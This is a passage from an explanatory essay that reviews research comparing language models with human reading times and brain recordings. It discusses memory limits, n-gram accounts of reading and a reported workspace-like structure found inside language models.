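Oh and Linzen attribute the reversal to models' superhuman memory, both long-term memory of the training data and short-term memory of the current text. An English-speaking child encounters at most 100 million words by age 12, while some models learn from up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. A transformer can also retrieve a word from thousands of words earlier, while people soon forget much of the exact wording of what they read. Oh and Linzen's explanation is a specific version of Kulveit's argument that a system's limits shape how it predicts.

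Several differences between people and models fit this explanation. When a text repeats a long passage, models predict the second copy almost perfectly, while people do not. People often accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because the nearby "table" interferes with their memory of the subject. Models make this error much less often. People also struggle far more than models' surprisal predicts with "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb.

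In *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022), Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues limited short-term memory directly by deleting all but the last few words before each prediction. The scores below show how much surprisal improved predictions of English readers' eye movements, per word and multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Parameters | Whole sentence so far | One preceding word |
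|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 5.6 | 7.4 |

Restricting the context helped the larger models most. GPT-2 small led GPT-2 XL by 1.3 when the whole sentence was available, but by only 0.2 when the models saw one preceding word. Kuribayashi and colleagues also found an advantage for short contexts in Japanese, but the restriction made almost no difference in their smallest English models.

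But no one reads with a memory of one word. A realistic limit would let a model remember recent words well and earlier ones less well, and training under such a limit produced a different result. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, multiplied each earlier word's influence by a number B that depends on its distance d:

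B(d) = 1 if d < E, and otherwise 1 − ((d − E + 1) / (n − E))^(1/(eα))

Here n is the length of the context, α controls how fast memory fades, e is about 2.718, and E is the length of a buffer in which memory is perfect. In their main experiments, E was 10 tokens (a few words) and α was 2. In a 110-token context, a token 9 places back would keep its full influence, one 10 places back would keep 57% of it, and one 59 places back would keep 12%.

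In one study, researchers trained small transformers on 10 million or 100 million words of text, much of it transcribed speech or material for children. For each of ten random starting points, they trained one model with fading memory and one without. The models with fading memory predicted text slightly better and were 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points more accurate at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But they fitted human reading times worse, with both amounts of training data and on both sets of readers.

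This is strong evidence against the general claim that adding a human limit makes a model's behaviour more human. The models were identical except for their memory and were trained on amounts of language that a child might hear. They also did not underestimate reading times for rare words, the usual sign of excessive long-term memory. Thamma and Heilbron conclude that more than one mechanism can make a model's skill and its fit to reading times diverge.

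Other studies of fading memory have had mixed results. Thamma and Heilbron report that Andrea de Varda and Marco Marelli improved the fit to reading times by adding a bias towards recent words to a trained model, but chose the strength of the bias to fit those times. Christian Clark and colleagues found no clear gain when they used the same kind of bias during training. A different bias improved the fit, though it acted over longer distances than human short-term memory and varied between parts of the network.

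Limiting the training data has a more consistent effect, but tighter limits are not always better. Thamma and Heilbron's models fitted reading times better after learning from 100 million words than from 10 million, with the same number of training steps. The Pythia models fitted reading times best after two billion tokens, well over ten times as many as Oh and Linzen estimate a 12-year-old has experienced. A Pythia model saved early in training has had fewer updates as well as less data. Training a model for many passes over the same two billion tokens would show which matters.

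### Reading times may depend on short word sequences

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer a different explanation for the reversal. An n-gram model predicts each word from only the n − 1 words before it. A bigram model, for example, counts how often "boat" follows "the". Michaelov and Levy propose that ordinary reading times mostly reflect such simple statistics, so models fit those times less well as they learn to use more complex patterns.

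Their reason is that reading is fast. The eyes usually stay on a word for less than 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs part of that time to plan the next movement. They estimate that the brain must start planning to leave a word within 450 milliseconds of the eyes first landing on the previous word. It is probably still activating the previous word's meaning at that point, so predictions that affect eye movements would, at least sometimes, have to rely on an incomplete understanding of the sentence.

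In eye-movement data from 470 people reading 55 short passages, surprisal based on single words or word pairs correlated better with reading times than surprisal based on three to five words. The counts used to compute surprisal came from collections of up to trillions of tokens, and larger collections did not reduce the correlation for single words and pairs. Ten Pythia models fit reading times best at about the point in training when their predictions were most similar to n-gram predictions.

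In these results, a simple word-pair counter trained on the same vast amount of data fits reading times well, which weakens the view that the amount of data alone makes a model's predictions unlike people's. The data become a problem only when a model has enough capacity to learn much more from them than word pairs. The proposal also explains Kuribayashi and colleagues' results, since a model that sees only one preceding word is in effect a word-pair, or bigram, model.

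Reliance on short word sequences does not clearly explain why fading memory made the models' fit to reading times worse. Thamma and Heilbron's models remembered the last few words perfectly, so they could have learned the same short sequences as the standard models. Measuring how closely each model's surprisal followed word-pair surprisal would show whether fading memory made the predictions less like those of an n-gram model.

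If Michaelov and Levy are right, the reversal is weaker evidence about human-likeness than it seems. A large model might come closer to people's eventual understanding of a sentence and still predict the first quarter of a second of reading badly. But their account concerns ordinary texts, so it does not explain away the evidence from repeated passages or from sentences such as "The old man the boat", where people have difficulties that models lack.

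Limits explain the reversal in reading times better than the training objective or task difficulty does, because the objective stayed the same and the fit got worse as difficulty increased. The relevant limit may be how little a reader can compute before the eyes move on, rather than how much a person has read or can remember. In vision, the harmonizer results point to the objective instead, because those networks matched the brain better without having less data or fewer units.

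### Language models compared with brain recordings

During training, language models' fit to brain recordings changes differently from their fit to reading times. *Alignment between Brains and AI* found that the match between language models and brain activity rises with the models' performance during training. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compares copies of models saved during training. It links the growth of a difference between their predictions of the left and right hemispheres to their formal linguistic competence, such as their ability to recognise grammatical sentences. Its Pythia copies were trained on about 30 million to 300 billion tokens, a range that includes the point where the fit to reading times peaks.

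*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) goes beyond such comparisons by directly changing how closely models resemble brain recordings. It trained some models to lose this resemblance while keeping their ability to predict text, and trained control models that kept the resemblance. The models that lost it did worse on a range of linguistic tasks. This is better evidence of a connection than a correlation, but the training may have removed information about language that any capable system needs. In that case, the resemblance would reflect useful knowledge that people and models share, without implying that they use it in the same way.

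There is less evidence about the effects of training that follows next-word prediction. The review *Large Language Models and Cognitive Science* (2024) describes research in which model size, the amount of training data and alignment training all significantly affected a model's similarity to brain activity. Alignment training is the later stage in which developers adjust how a model behaves, and it includes instruction tuning. Instruction tuning adds new examples as well as changing what the model learns to do, so its effect on brain match does not isolate the effect of the objective. To control for the extra text, researchers could train another model to predict the same text without any reward for following instructions.

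### A workspace-like structure in language models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report that the internal organisation of language models resembles the one described by the global workspace theory of consciousness. This is a resemblance in internal organisation, rather than in behaviour or correlation with brain recordings. According to the theory, most of the brain's processing is automatic and inaccessible, but a small part becomes available to many processes at once. People can report this part, reason with it and use it flexibly.

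To look for something like a global workspace in language models, Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, named after the table of derivatives that records how each output of a system responds to a small change in each input. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how activity inside a model affects its eventual output, averaged over many contexts. If slightly increasing one pattern of activity makes the word "spider" more likely later on in most contexts, the lens labels that pattern "spider", even if the model is about to write "eight". Gurnee and colleagues call the set of such patterns the J-space, and conclude that it has all five properties they looked for in a workspace.

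The lens selects patterns by their effect on words, which partly explains why the model can put them into words. It would be more informative to find that the model also needs these patterns for reasoning, because the lens does not select for that.

The researchers also knew what they were looking for, because the theory developed by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux had inspired much of the work, as Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the J-space in a band of the model's middle layers. They commented at Anthropic's invitation after several rounds of discussion, and the report changed partly in response to their questions. Their expertise makes the commentary valuable, but it is not an independent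 replication. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model and argues that the findings demonstrate neither the presence nor the absence of subjective experience.

If the structure is real, every theory in this debate could explain it. A model trained to predict people's words might acquire a workspace because the people who wrote them have one. Or reasoning in several steps might be so demanding that any system able to do it needs a place where many processes can share results. Limited capacity could also force a model to keep only a few things widely available. Finally, the architecture might encourage sharing because all the blocks of a transformer use the same residual stream.

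Researchers cannot separate these explanations by studying only models that began with next-word prediction on human text. They would need to run the same tests on untrained transformers and on copies saved throughout training, to see whether the structure comes from the architecture and, if not, when it appears. They could then train the same architecture on easy and hard versions of a task that doesn't use human language, such as one based on chess games that programs have played against themselves. The lens would have to measure effects on moves instead of words. If a workspace appeared only in models trained on the hard version, difficulty would be a better explanation than imitation of people.
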